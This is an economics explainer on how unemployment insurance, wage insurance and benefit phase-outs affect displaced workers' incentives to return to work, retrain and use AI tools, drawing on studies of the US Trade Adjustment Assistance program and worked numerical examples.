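A worker on unemployment insurance (UI) loses it when she takes a full-time job, so the job adds much less to her income than its wage. Wage insurance increases that gain by covering, for a limited time, part of the gap between her old wage and a lower new one. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, found that people laid off at around age 50 returned to work sooner if they could claim wage insurance, with no detectable fall in their pay. However, the insurance payment falls by a share of each later raise, and the American program had a benefit cliff.

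Suppose a single worker loses a $60,000 job to AI and draws UI at a rate of $30,000 a year. If she takes a job at $50,000, her income rises by $20,000 a year, so her participation tax rate is 60% before other taxes. Wage insurance that paid half of the $10,000 wage gap would add $5,000 a year and lower the rate to 50%. Payroll tax would add about 8 percentage points in both cases, because it applies to wages but not to either benefit.

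### How much unemployment insurance she stands to lose

Many states replace about half of a worker's old wage, up to a cap, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Monetary Entitlement*. Half of her old $60,000 wage is $577 a week. At the start of 2026, 21 states and Washington, DC, had caps below that, according to the department's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws Effective January 2026* (2026). A few other states would pay her well over half her old wage. The table applies four states' rules to her $50,000 offer, assuming her old pay was steady and leaving out wage insurance.

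| State | Weekly benefit | Participation tax rate while benefits last | Most she can draw in total | Total as a share of the new job's first-year pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida | $275 | 29% | $3,300 | 7% |
| California | $450 | 47% | $11,700 | 23% |
| New York | $576 | 60% | $14,976 | 30% |
| Oregon | $750 | 78% | $19,500 | 39% |

The participation tax rate overstates what the job costs her over a full year, because UI runs out. In New York she gives up at most about $15,000 by starting work at once. If she has ten weeks of benefits left, she gives up $5,760, or 12% of her first year's pay. Once her benefits run out, wage insurance would make her participation tax rate −10%.

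The caps also lower the rates that well-paid workers face. A Californian who earned $120,000 gets the same $450 a week, so a new job paying $100,000 carries a participation tax rate of only 23%. But her benefit replaces less than a fifth of her old pay, so she may have to take a poor job quickly if she has few savings.

Massachusetts is the only state that pays UI for more than 26 weeks, and the federal-state program that adds weeks when unemployment is high is not active anywhere, according to CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* Arkansas and Florida stop at 12 weeks. The Minneapolis Fed's *Varied unemployment insurance criteria make for uneven worker experiences* estimates that a rough measure of UI eligibility fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2000 and 2024, and would have fallen by only 2.8 points if states had kept their 2000 maximum number of weeks.

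Many unemployed people get no UI. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics report that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied. Most freelancers and many recent graduates don't qualify. UI neither supports these people nor discourages them from taking a job.

### Part-time work

UI often leaves the worker little reason to take more than a few hours of part-time work while she looks for a better job. Every state ignores some part-time earnings, but above that amount, the benefit usually falls by a dollar for each dollar earned. In most states, the benefit also ends once weekly pay reaches the full weekly benefit.

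Suppose her state has these rules and ignores earnings up to a fifth of her weekly benefit, or $115:

| Weekly part-time pay | UI | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $577 | $577 |
| $115 | $577 | $692 |
| $300 | $392 | $692 |
| $576 | $116 | $692 |
| $577 | $0 | $577 |

When her weekly pay is between $115 and $576, her effective marginal tax rate is 100%. Earning one dollar above $576 ends her benefit and leaves her $115 a week worse off.

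Some states reduce UI by less than a dollar for each dollar earned. Minnesota takes 50 cents, Connecticut about 67 cents, and California about 75 cents once earnings pass $100 a week. But where eligibility ends when earnings reach the full benefit amount, a lower reduction rate makes the cliff larger. At a 50% rate with no disregard, she would still be getting $289 a week just before losing it all.

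These rates also overstate the loss for someone who stays unemployed long enough to use up her benefits. Most states cap the total dollars a worker can draw, so a smaller payment this week usually leaves more for later. A part-time worker who expects to reach the cap is partly postponing her benefits. She loses the money for good only if she finds full-time work before she would have drawn it.

### How much do benefits and bonuses affect the return to work?

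Equitable Growth, a think tank that favors more generous UI, cites research using California records from 2000 to 2020 that found UI did little to reduce how much people worked. It also cites evidence that longer benefits help people find jobs that suit them better, especially women, nonwhite workers and people with less education. After North Carolina cut the amount and duration of its benefits in 2013, workers ended up in lower-paid and less suitable jobs.

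Other research finds larger costs. Hyman and colleagues cite studies that compare UI's value to recipients with its cost to the government, after accounting for changes in work and taxes. The ratio of value to cost is generally between 0.4 and 1. At 0.4, the government spends $2.50 for each dollar of value to recipients. Most of this range implies that people stay unemployed longer when benefits are more generous.

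Longer unemployment benefits can either raise or lower a worker's next wage. They give her time to wait for a better job, but employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for longer. Hyman and colleagues use an earlier estimate that wage offers fall by about 2.4% for every three months without work. At that rate, a worker who could get $50,000 a year now would be offered about $1,200 a year less after waiting three months. Waiting raises her wage only if the extra time brings offers that more than make up for this decline.

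Reemployment bonuses reward people for finding a job quickly and keeping it for a set time. In experiments in Illinois, New Jersey and elsewhere, they increased employment, but the effects were much smaller than those of wage insurance in the American study. The bonuses were also only about a tenth as large as the average wage insurance payment, so the experiments don't show which has the larger effect per dollar. Partial UI, which pays reduced benefits to people in part-time jobs, also had smaller effects than wage insurance. It mainly encourages temporary work, while wage insurance supports a move into a lasting job.

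Unlike wage insurance, a bonus doesn't shrink when the worker gets a raise. But it gives no extra help to someone who can find only a much lower-paid job.

### What wage insurance pays

Hyman and colleagues use a formula that applies whenever the new wage is below the old one:

*Total pay = new wage + share × (old wage − new wage)*

If wage insurance replaces 50% of lost wages, a worker who moves from a $60,000 job to a $50,000 job receives $50,000 + 0.5 × $10,000, or $55,000. If she then gets a raise to $54,000, her wage insurance falls from $5,000 to $3,000, so her total pay rises by only $2,000. Her benefit falls by half of every raise until she is back at $60,000. Counting payroll tax and the 19.3% income tax rate that Hyman and colleagues assume, her effective marginal tax rate is about 67%.

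The payment is structured like a negative income tax. Multiplying out the formula gives a guarantee of $30,000 (half her old wage), a 50% phase-out rate and a break-even income of $60,000. But she gets nothing unless she works, so wage insurance encourages her to take a job, even though it discourages her from earning more once she has one.

It helps most with low offers. If UI pays half the old wage and wage insurance covers half the gap, with no caps, the participation tax rate is 50% for every job that pays less than the old one:

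| New job | Participation tax rate with UI alone | Wage insurance per year | Participation tax rate with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30,000 | 100% | $15,000 | 50% |
| $40,000 | 75% | $10,000 | 50% |
| $50,000 | 60% | $5,000 | 50% |
| $60,000 | 50% | $0 | 50% |

Wage insurance also reduces the reward for waiting for a better job. Suppose she could take the $50,000 job today or wait three months on UI for one that pays $55,000. Before taxes, waiting leaves her ahead after about 15 months without wage insurance and about 27 months with it. It takes longer with wage insurance because she gives up more income while she waits and then keeps only half of the extra pay for two years. The main economic argument against the policy is that this could lead people to settle for worse jobs.

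### The American program and its $50,000 limit

The United States has offered wage insurance through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. The insurance began as a pilot in 2002 and became permanent in 2009. Between 2009 and 2021, more than 30,000 people received an average of about $5,600 each.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the program pays half of the wage gap for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000 in total. The worker must:

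- be at least 50 years old
- earn less than in her old job and no more than $50,000 a year
- work full time, or at least 20 hours a week while in approved training
- work for a different employer

The two years start when she finds a job or when her UI runs out, whichever comes first. A worker who is still unemployed six months after her UI ends can therefore get payments for only a year and a half, which gives her another reason to return to work quickly.

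The $50,000 earnings limit is a benefit cliff. If the worker is 50 and takes the job at exactly $50,000, she gets $5,000 a year in wage insurance. At $50,001 she gets nothing and would need to earn $55,000 to make up the loss. The limit makes waiting for the $55,000 job even less attractive, because for two years that job would pay no more than the $50,000 job does with wage insurance. Waiting would then leave her ahead only after about 39 months.

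She would probably notice the cliff, because states must check each recipient's wages at least once a month and recalculate the payment after every change. If they expect her to earn more than $50,000 in a year, they stop her payments for the rest of that year. This loss is easier to see than a cut in a yearly credit such as the EITC.

Even so, Hyman and colleagues find no unusually large number of new jobs paying just under the limit. But some workers may have turned down better offers without producing a visible spike. Women in Connecticut's Jobs First program cut their earnings without producing one.

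The $10,000 maximum can remove the penalty for a raise, and it does not create a cliff. A worker whose pay fell from $80,000 to $45,000 receives payments at a rate of $17,500 a year, so she reaches the maximum in about seven months. If she gets a raise to $49,000 soon after starting, she reaches it a few weeks later but still gets the full $10,000. But only about 15% of recipients reached the maximum, so most lost some of their benefits when their pay rose.

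Congress has let the program lapse, and people who lost their jobs after June 30, 2022 can't get it (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). Service workers had already lost access under petitions filed from July 1, 2021 (U.S. Department of Labor, *TEGL 24 20 Attachment 1*). Most office workers would therefore have been excluded even before the lapse.

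### Comparing workers on either side of age 50

Because the program had a minimum age, Hyman and colleagues could compare people laid off just after turning 50 with people laid off slightly younger. The two groups should otherwise be similar, since workers can't choose their age at a mass layoff. The study linked federal layoff records to quarterly earnings data for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

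Disability benefit rules also become more lenient at age 50, which leads some people to stop working, so a simple comparison at that age would be misleading. To correct for this, the study used workers whose applications for trade assistance the Labor Department had rejected as a comparison group. These workers faced the same change in disability rules but could not get wage insurance. Subtracting the change in their outcomes at age 50 from the change among approved workers should leave the effect of wage insurance.

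| Change at age 50, two years after the layoff | Approved workers | Rejected workers | Estimated effect of wage insurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | About 16.5 points |
| Earnings as a share of old pay | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | About 14 points |

Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The effect faded to about zero after four years, because by then ineligible workers had also found work. Eligible workers spent about three months less out of work after the layoff. Over four years they earned $18,260 (27%) more, not counting wage insurance payments.

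About two-thirds of the gain came from being employed more of the time. The rest came from higher earnings while employed, mostly in the fourth year.

The study did not find that eligible workers started on lower pay. In their first full quarter back at work, they earned $338 more than the $7,929 that slightly younger workers earned, though the data are consistent with anything from an 11% fall to a 20% rise. Hyman and colleagues suggest that eligible workers accepted lower offers than they otherwise would have, but that by returning to work sooner, they avoided the decline in offers that comes with a long spell out of work.

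Supporters of wage insurance had also hoped it would help people move into growing industries. About two-thirds of workers changed industry within four years, but those who could get wage insurance were no more likely to do so than those who couldn't.

### How strong is the evidence?

Much of the estimated $18,260 effect comes from the rejected workers. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a summary of the study, reports that their four-year earnings dropped by about $14,000 at age 50. Approved workers therefore gained only about $4,000 at that age, and most of the estimate corrects for losses that it is assumed they would have had without wage insurance.

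Some evidence supports this correction. Disability rules loosen again at 55, when access to wage insurance doesn't change, and approved workers' employment and earnings fell at that age by about as much as rejected workers' did at 50. I think this makes a positive effect likely, but I am less confident in the exact figure of $18,260, because Hyman and colleagues' estimates range from about $12,000 to $22,000, depending on which layoffs they include.

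The alternative to wage insurance was also unusual. Approved workers under 50 could get extended UI for up to three years if they enrolled in training. Some of the employment gap may therefore be due to younger workers who were still in training, and the gap might be smaller if the alternative were ordinary UI. When Hyman and colleagues simulated a shorter UI period, the effect on time out of work fell by no more than 7%. But their simulation leaves out training and reproduces only about half of the effect they measured.

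An earlier study, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), was less favorable. It compared 2,030 laid-off workers in Virginia who were 45 to 49 or 50 to 54. The older group was more likely to be working during the first three years, but after that it earned the same as the younger group or slightly less. The later study is better evidence about wage insurance because it uses a much larger sample and accounts for how employment and earnings after a layoff decline with age. The Virginia results still suggest that wage insurance may do no more for long-run earnings than training does.

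### Did the program pay for itself?

Hyman and colleagues estimate that wage insurance saved the government money, because people who returned to work sooner drew less UI and paid more tax:

| Per eligible worker | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Wage insurance payments | $2,970 |
| Administration | $149 |
| Savings on UI and extra tax revenue | $10,818 |
| Net saving | About $7,700 |

The payment figure is lower than the $5,600 average because it includes eligible people who never claimed. The estimate leaves out any savings on disability benefits and training, and counting them would make the program look better.

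Slightly over half of the $10,818 comes from lower UI spending, and a new program might not produce that saving. Trade-displaced workers could draw UI for years, so the government saved money even when someone went back to work after 15 months instead of 18. With ordinary UI, both dates fall after benefits have ended, so the government would save nothing on UI.

If the full earnings gain is real, the extra tax revenue alone would cover the cost. If the gain is closer to the $4,000 seen among approved workers, it would bring in only about $1,000 in tax against a cost of about $3,100, so the program would need substantial UI savings to pay for itself. The trade program apparently had such savings, since the study still finds a net saving when it uses approved workers alone.

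### Programs in Canada and Germany

Wage insurance had much weaker results in Canada and Germany than in the United States, probably because few people there used it. Hyman and colleagues compare the three countries' programs.

| Program | Share of the gap it paid | Main restriction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, from 2009 | 50% for two years | Age 50 or over, earning no more than $50,000 | Faster return to work |
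| Canada, Earnings Supplement Project | 75% for two years | Full-time job within 26 weeks | Modest effects, with low take-up |
| Germany | 50% in the first year, 30% in the second | Age 50 or over, and workers had to apply before starting the job | Little or no clear effect, with low take-up |

The Canadian program was a randomized trial in five cities. Its 75% share made low-paid jobs more attractive than they were under the American program, but a worker who got a raise would lose 75 cents of each extra dollar. In a follow-up survey, the main reason people gave for not using the program was that they couldn't find a suitable full-time job within the 26-week deadline. The American pilot had the same deadline and also reached few people. After the US government dropped the deadline in 2009, more workers took part, and over 30% of eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks to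 find them.

In Germany, researchers sent information about the program to randomly chosen workers. This raised awareness but only slightly increased use, so the trial couldn't precisely measure the program's effect on employment. Other German studies found minimal effects, which they attributed to the need for advance approval and a lack of interest from job agencies.

The Self-Sufficiency Project, the Canadian experiment with welfare recipients, had results more like the American ones. It paid people who found full-time work half of the gap between their earnings and a fixed target. It raised employment and earnings and paid for itself, according to Hyman and colleagues, but its effect on work faded in the long run. The participants also had much less work experience than most displaced workers.

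The foreign results reflect deadlines and paperwork more than whether wage insurance works when people can easily get it. Even in the United States, a survey found that only 53% of workers eligible for trade assistance knew about wage insurance.

### Is it fair to pay people according to their old wage?

Dynan and colleagues raise the objection that wage insurance treats people with the same job differently. Suppose three people who used to earn $60,000, $90,000 and $50,000 each start a job that pays $50,000. If wage insurance paid half of the difference between their old and new earnings, with no maximum, they would receive $5,000, $20,000 and nothing, respectively. The largest payment would go to the person who has probably had the most chance to save.

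Wage insurance pays more to people who earned more, and one defense is that insurance works this way. The Upjohn Institute's *President Obama Proposes Wage Insurance Program* describes wage insurance as social insurance rather than a transfer of income. UI also pays more to people who earned more, although its caps limit the difference. Dynan and colleagues suggest financing wage insurance with a tax on employed workers, so that recipients would have paid for their own protection. The defense is weaker if the money comes from general taxes, because people who never earned much would help pay for the largest benefits.

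A fixed target like the one in the Self-Sufficiency Project avoids the problem because everyone with the same earnings gets the same payment, but it does less for a worker whose pay has fallen a long way and is still above the target. A maximum payment is a compromise that limits what high earners receive without creating a cliff. The $50,000 earnings limit also reserves payments for people with modest wages, but a worker whose earnings rise above it loses the whole payment at once.

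### Would it work for younger office workers?

The American estimates apply most directly to workers who lost their jobs at about 50, while the average displaced worker in the United States is about 40. The approved workers in the study had earned about $45,000 on average, and 17% had a college degree, compared with 28% of displaced workers generally.

The study found no significant differences in the effect by education, sex, race or local unemployment. That is mildly encouraging for college-educated office workers, but small differences would have been hard to detect. The study provides little evidence about younger people at any level of education. A 35-year-old has 30 more years to benefit from waiting for a better job, so taking a worse one to get wage insurance could cost her much more in the long run. But she may also be more willing to use the payment to start over in a new industry.

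The earnings limit would also exclude many office workers. Someone whose pay falls from $75,000 to $55,000 a year would get nothing. Raising the limit would cover this worker, but also people with larger wage gaps, whose payments would cost more.

A program for AI job losses would also have to decide who qualifies. Trade Adjustment Assistance investigators already had to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, and they approved about 61% of petitions. Dynan and colleagues expect it to be especially hard to show that AI caused a particular layoff. They suggest either basing eligibility on signs such as mass layoffs, shrinking occupations or large earnings losses, or covering everyone who is laid off, which would cost more.

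The effects of a large program are harder to predict. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new UI claims were eligible for the trade program's wage insurance, and employers generally didn't know which applicants were eligible. If most applicants were, employers might offer lower wages. If an employer cut its offer from $50,000 to $48,000, a worker with wage insurance would lose only $1,000 because the government would pay the other $1,000. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), written by the same researchers for the New York Fed, warns that lower offers would reduce the benefit to workers.

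People with wage insurance could also take jobs that other unemployed people would have filled. The trade program had too few participants for this to matter much. But if AI had left many people competing for few jobs, total employment could rise by far less than the study's estimates imply, which also matters for how generous UI should be. A trial could measure both effects by offering wage insurance to all displaced workers in some cities and to none in others, then tracking wages and employment for everyone looking for work in both groups of cities.

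## How do phase-outs change the incentive to retrain?

A phase-out discourages retraining when it takes a larger share of the later wage gains than of the pay a worker gives up while she trains. A temporary benefit can encourage retraining, because it replaces part of her lost pay during the course and ends before she earns most of the gains. There is little direct evidence on how many workers skip training because of phase-outs. Which course a worker chooses can matter just as much.

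### Retraining as an investment

A worker who retrains gives up pay now for higher pay later. Leaving interest aside, her return is

*Net return = (1 − rate on gains) × yearly gain × years worked − (1 − rate on pay given up) × pay given up − cost of the course*

If a worker stops working to train, the effective tax rate on the pay she gives up is the participation tax rate of her current job. The rate on any increase in pay after training is the average effective marginal tax rate between her old and new pay.

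Suppose a worker gives up a $30,000 job for a year to take a free course, then earns $8,000 a year more for ten years. At a rate of 20% throughout, she gives up $24,000 of take-home pay and keeps $64,000 of the gains, so she comes out $40,000 ahead. If the rate on the gains is 75% instead, she keeps only $20,000 and ends up $4,000 behind.

A high rate would not cause this loss if it applied equally to the wages she gives up while training and the extra wages she earns afterward. At a uniform 75%, she would also give up less take-home pay, so training would still leave her $12,500 ahead. A uniform rate reduces the gain but can't turn it into a loss unless she has costs besides lost wages. If she paid $15,000 for the course herself, she would end up $2,500 behind at the same rate.

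Later gains are worth less because money received sooner can earn interest. At a discount rate of 6.5% a year, the $40,000 return falls to about $22,000, and the effective tax rate on gains at which training stops paying off falls from 70% to about 58%.

### When a benefit encourages training

The $18,000 benefit from the first section, with its 50% phase-out, would pay this worker $3,000 a year in her current job, $18,000 while she trains full time, and nothing once she earns $38,000. The table leaves out taxes and other benefits.

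| Benefit | Income given up during the course | Income gained over ten years | Net return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $30,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| 50% phase-out, permanent | $15,000 | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| 50% phase-out, ends after two years | $15,000 | $77,000 | $62,000 |
| 50% phase-out, permanent, but not paid to trainees | $33,000 | $50,000 | $17,000 |
| Full benefit up to $30,000 of earnings, then nothing, permanent | $30,000 | −$100,000 | −$130,000 |

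The two-year benefit makes training more attractive than it would be with no benefit, because it covers half of her lost pay during the course and reduces her gains for only one year afterward. A program for displaced workers that lasted two or three years could therefore encourage retraining, if it kept paying people who enrolled.

Even the permanent phase-out has a mixed effect. It lowers her net return by $15,000, but she gives up only half as much income during the course, which could decide whether a worker with few savings retrains. Wage insurance helps less, since it pays nothing during a full-time course and takes a share of each later raise. Dynan and colleagues list a weaker incentive to build skills among its drawbacks.

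Training can also push a former office worker over the income limit for health insurance subsidies. If it raises a single worker's pay from $55,000 to $65,000, and her marketplace plan costs $14,000 a year, as in the earlier example, she loses a subsidy of about $8,500. She also pays about $2,000 more in payroll and income tax, so she is roughly $500 a year worse off. She would avoid this loss if the better job came with health insurance.

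### A nursing career in Miami

In *Benefits Cliffs and the Financial Incentives for Career Advancement*, Altig, Ilin and colleagues (2020) calculate the return to training for a hypothetical 25-year-old mother in Miami with children aged four and six. She sells popcorn full time for $8.92 an hour. She can train as a nursing assistant, then study for another year to become a licensed practical nurse and two more to become a registered nurse. Grants cover her tuition, and she works part time while she studies.

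The table shows how much each step adds to her resources after taxes and basic expenses:

| Step | Ages 25 to 27 | Ages 25 to 33 | Lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popcorn seller to nursing assistant | +$3,000 | +$23,000 | +$41,000 |
| Nursing assistant to practical nurse | −$4,000 | +$3,000 | +$56,000 |
| Practical nurse to registered nurse | $0 | −$8,000 | +$103,000 |

By age 33, becoming a practical nurse has raised her after-tax income by $37,000, but lost benefits and higher expenses offset about nine-tenths of that. When she starts work as a registered nurse at 30, she loses SNAP, her child care subsidy, the EITC and her children's public health coverage, and her housing voucher shrinks. The lifetime gains are still large because she keeps the higher pay for decades after her children grow up.

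These figures apply only if she receives every benefit she qualifies for, including the child care subsidy and housing voucher that most eligible families do not get. A mother without the subsidy or voucher has less to lose by training.

Few people in her position go on to further training. In a federal program that prepared low-income people for health care jobs, only 3% of those who completed nursing assistant training went on to train as practical or registered nurses. Altig and colleagues attribute this only partly to benefit cliffs. Participants also had trouble paying for child care and combining work with study, and some sites offered no further courses.

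Extra help around the time of the new job can remove the short-term loss. A small Florida program lets parents who lose their child care subsidy pay half the cost in the first year and three-quarters in the second. In a version of the calculation set in Orlando, the mother with this help gains about $2,000 in resources when she becomes a registered nurse, rather than losing about $2,000. A pilot in Washington, DC, goes further by compensating families for benefits they lose as their earnings rise.

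Taxpayers could gain from such help if it led more people to train. The study estimates that governments gain a net $289,000 over the mother's lifetime if she advances from nursing assistant to registered nurse, and that they are already ahead by the time she is 33. This is an upper estimate because a family on the waiting list would probably take her voucher or child care place.

But removing a later cliff does not help a trainee pay her bills during the course. In a simulation for Jackson, Mississippi, the state covers a trainee's child care for two years after she leaves cash welfare and helps with her transport. This adds about $7,500 to her resources in the first year, but she still can't meet her basic expenses until she graduates. Adding SNAP and training grants only halves the shortfall.

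### Tax credits and skills

Whether the EITC helps people build skills depends on how they learn. Heckman, Lochner and Cossa (2003) used the credit to compare two models. In one, people learn by doing their jobs, so a credit that draws them into work also builds their skills, and a phase-out that leads them to work fewer hours reduces how much they learn. In the other, learning takes time away from paid work, so the credit changes both the cost of learning and the reward for it.

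A parent of two on the rising part of the EITC schedule loses $1.40 for each dollar of pay she gives up to retrain, because her credit falls too. If her later raises are in the phase-out range, she keeps 79 cents of each dollar. If her pay is in the phase-out range both before and after retraining, the 21% rate cancels out because it reduces her loss from forgone pay and her gain from later raises by the same proportion.

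An unmarried mother of two earning $30,000 would lose her entire EITC of about $6,030 if she trained without pay from January to December, because she would have no earnings that calendar year. If she trained from September to August and then started a $38,000 job, she would earn $20,000 in the first calendar year and about $12,700 in the second. On the 2026 schedule, her credits for the two years would total about $12,380, slightly more than the $12,060 she would have received without training.

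British evidence suggests that tax credits slightly reduce education. *Female Labor Supply, Human Capital, and Welfare Reform* (Blundell, Costa Dias and colleagues, 2016) models how women in the UK choose education and work over their lives. An earlier draft, *Female Labour Supply, Human Capital and Welfare Reform* (2013), simulates reforms that made in-work credits more generous, cut their taper from 70% to 55% and raised support for families without work.

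| Simulated result | Before the reforms | After, with the 55% taper | After, with the old 70% taper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women with only basic schooling | 31.1% | 31.8% | 31.6% |
| Women with a university education | 23.2% | 22.8% | 22.9% |
| Change in single mothers' employment | – | +2.3 points | +0.2 points |

The taper rate affected single mothers' employment but had almost no effect on education. The credits probably reduced education mainly by raising the incomes of women with little schooling, which made further study less worthwhile. These findings concern young women's first choices about education, so they are a weak guide to what a laid-off 45-year-old would do.

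In the model, full-time work raised women's later wages, especially for those with more education, while part-time work raised them very little. A phase-out that leads a worker to work part-time instead of full-time could therefore reduce her pay long after the benefit has ended.

### Benefits during a course

A trainee's UI benefits can depend on whether the state has approved her course. Under federal law, states can't deny UI to someone because she is in approved training, and she doesn't have to look for work during it. If she enrolls in a full-time course without approval, the state may decide that she is not available for work and stop her benefits. Approval doesn't usually add weeks of benefits, so a trainee in Florida still gets at most 12. A few states, including California and Washington, pay some trainees for longer.

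SNAP has a separate rule for students. People aged 18 to 49 who attend college at least half time can't receive it unless they qualify for an exemption. The main exemptions are for:

- students who work at least 20 hours a week
- parents caring for a child under six
- single parents who study full time and have a child under 12
- people placed in the course by certain government training programs

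One of those programs operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main federal law that funds job training. A laid-off 40-year-old without children could lose SNAP if she enrolled in a community college course on her own, but keep it if a WIOA office placed her in the same course. Enrolling on her own creates a benefit cliff for her even though her earnings don't rise.

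Whether SNAP counts money for training as income also depends on the source. It excludes federal Pell Grants for students and WIOA training allowances. It generally counts a training allowance from a state or local program as earnings, except for any part that reimburses expenses. A $1,000 monthly allowance of that kind would reduce a family's SNAP benefit by about $240 a month if the family had no housing deduction. Adults' wages from on-the-job training usually count as well.

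Other recent rules favor short courses and AI skills. The 2025 budget law opened Pell Grants to approved job-training courses of at least 8 but less than 15 weeks, starting in July 2026. In August 2025, the Labor Department encouraged states and local agencies to use WIOA money for AI skills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor*.

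### How much does training raise pay?

The best evidence on displaced workers comes from the training side of Trade Adjustment Assistance. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) tracked about 300,000 workers. The Labor Department assigned applications to investigators, some of whom approved more cases than others, so similar workers had different chances of getting help.

Workers who used the program gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who didn't retrain. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. But the yearly gain had shrunk to nothing by the tenth year. The gains faded only in states with short training courses, and Hyman suggests the skills became obsolete.

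The program was also expensive, spending about $10,000 a year on training and $15,000 a year on extended UI for each trainee, typically for two years. Hyman estimates a yearly rate of return between 0% and 9.1%, and treats this as a lower bound because some approved workers never used the program.

Programs that train people for specific industries have had more lasting effects. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomized evaluations with 6,465 participants. The programs work with local employers and prepare people for jobs in fields such as health care and information technology. They raised earnings by 14% to 38% in the year after training. In the three evaluations that followed people for at least five years, the gains were still 12% to 34% in the latest year measured.

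These programs screened applicants for basic skills and often for motivation before the lottery. Comparing the lottery's winners and losers is fair because both groups passed the screening, but a program that admitted everyone might do worse. One of the eight programs had little effect on earnings.

The range of results shows how much the choice of course matters. In the earlier example, the $8,000 raise was 27% of the worker's old pay. If her pay rose by only 12%, or $3,600 a year, a year-long course would leave her $4,800 ahead after ten years, even at a 20% rate. A four-month course that brought the full $8,000 raise would leave her $12,000 ahead over the same period, even at a 75% rate, because she would give up only $8,000 of take-home pay.

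### Will the new skill last?

A high rate on the gains also makes a worker wait longer to recover what she gave up. For the original year-long course, the wait is:

| Rate on the gains | Years of higher pay needed to break even |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 3.75 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 75% | 12 |

At 20%, the course could still pay off for a 58-year-old who plans to work until 65, but at 75% it would not pay off for anyone over about 52 with the same plan. Age can also weaken the effect of phase-outs, because a parent whose children are nearly grown will soon lose her child care subsidy and child-related credits whether she trains or not.

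AI could shorten the useful life of a skill for workers of any age. Suppose the $8,000 gain shrinks by $800 each year and disappears after ten years, as in the trade program. The gains total $44,000. Training still nets the worker $11,200 if the gains face a 20% rate, but it loses $2,000 at a 50% rate. Dynan and colleagues favor courses short enough for workers to return to a job quickly and retrain later if they need to.

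Recent results on retraining workers from AI-exposed jobs are encouraging. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared people in WIOA-funded training with similar people who received only job-search help. For trainees from highly exposed occupations, the earnings gain rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from learning skills useful alongside AI.

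The participants were mostly displaced workers with lower incomes, and one of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the results don't generalize to everyone. Hiring was also strong in 2022, which may have helped trainees change occupations.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) is less encouraging. It uses more than 23 million WIOA records from 2017 to 2023 and finds that the program rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field, and some of their wage gains may have been a recovery from unusually low pay. The two studies are hard to compare because the 2026 study measures how routine a job is, while Hyman, Lahey and colleagues measure the extent to which AI can do its tasks. The 2026 study also covers WIOA participants in general, not only those who took a course.

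The guarantee may also make a worker more willing to train for an uncertain occupation, because she knows she will have some income if AI takes over that job too. But a guarantee designed for low earners offers little protection to someone used to a much higher salary. In the British model, benefits protected women with basic schooling well against falling wages but did little for graduates.

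## How do phase-outs change the incentive to use AI tools?

No published study appears to have tested whether phase-outs affect how much people use AI tools, so this section relies on a simple model and indirect evidence. In the model, a high effective marginal tax rate encourages workers to take the gains from AI as free time instead of income, but gives them little reason to avoid learning the tools. Employees often don't face this choice, because faster work brings them more money only if their employer raises their pay. Benefits can also affect how many jobs employers automate, and that effect depends heavily on who pays for the benefits.

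### More income or more time

Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper charges by the job and earns $40,000 a year for 1,600 hours of work. An AI tool lets her finish 20% more work in an hour, which raises her hourly earnings from $25 to $30. She can work the same hours and earn $8,000 more a year, or earn the same income in about 267 fewer hours.

| Effective marginal tax rate | Take-home pay for an extra hour, before the tool | With the tool | What she keeps of the $8,000 |
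| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | $17.50 | $21 | $5,600 |
| 80% | $5 | $6 | $1,600 |

If she values an hour of free time at $10, she will use the tool to earn more at the 30% rate and to work less at the 80% rate. A benefit cliff creates an even stronger incentive to work less. If someone earns $30,000 and would lose an $18,000 benefit by earning any more, using the same tool to earn $36,000 would leave her $12,000 worse off.

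However, the tool raises take-home pay per hour by 20% at either rate. A worker who has faced an 80% rate for years, and can choose her hours, has probably already cut them until another free hour is worth only about $5 to her. She might then work more if she can take home $6 an hour. The incentive to take more free time is clearest for someone whose clients or habits have fixed her hours, or who starts receiving a benefit around the time she starts using the tool.

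### Is the tool still worth learning?

Suppose the bookkeeper needs 40 unpaid hours to learn the tool. If she takes the gain as time, she gets those hours back in about eight weeks, whatever her tax rate. If she takes it as money, she gives up $1,000 of earnings and then earns $8,000 a year more, so she breaks even in a month and a half. As with retraining, a rate that applies equally to the lost pay and the gains doesn't change the break-even time.

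The cost of the tool can matter more. If her taxes and benefits are based on her profit, a $1,200 subscription costs her $240 at an 80% effective marginal tax rate. If they are calculated without deducting business expenses, she pays the full $1,200 out of a $1,600 gain.

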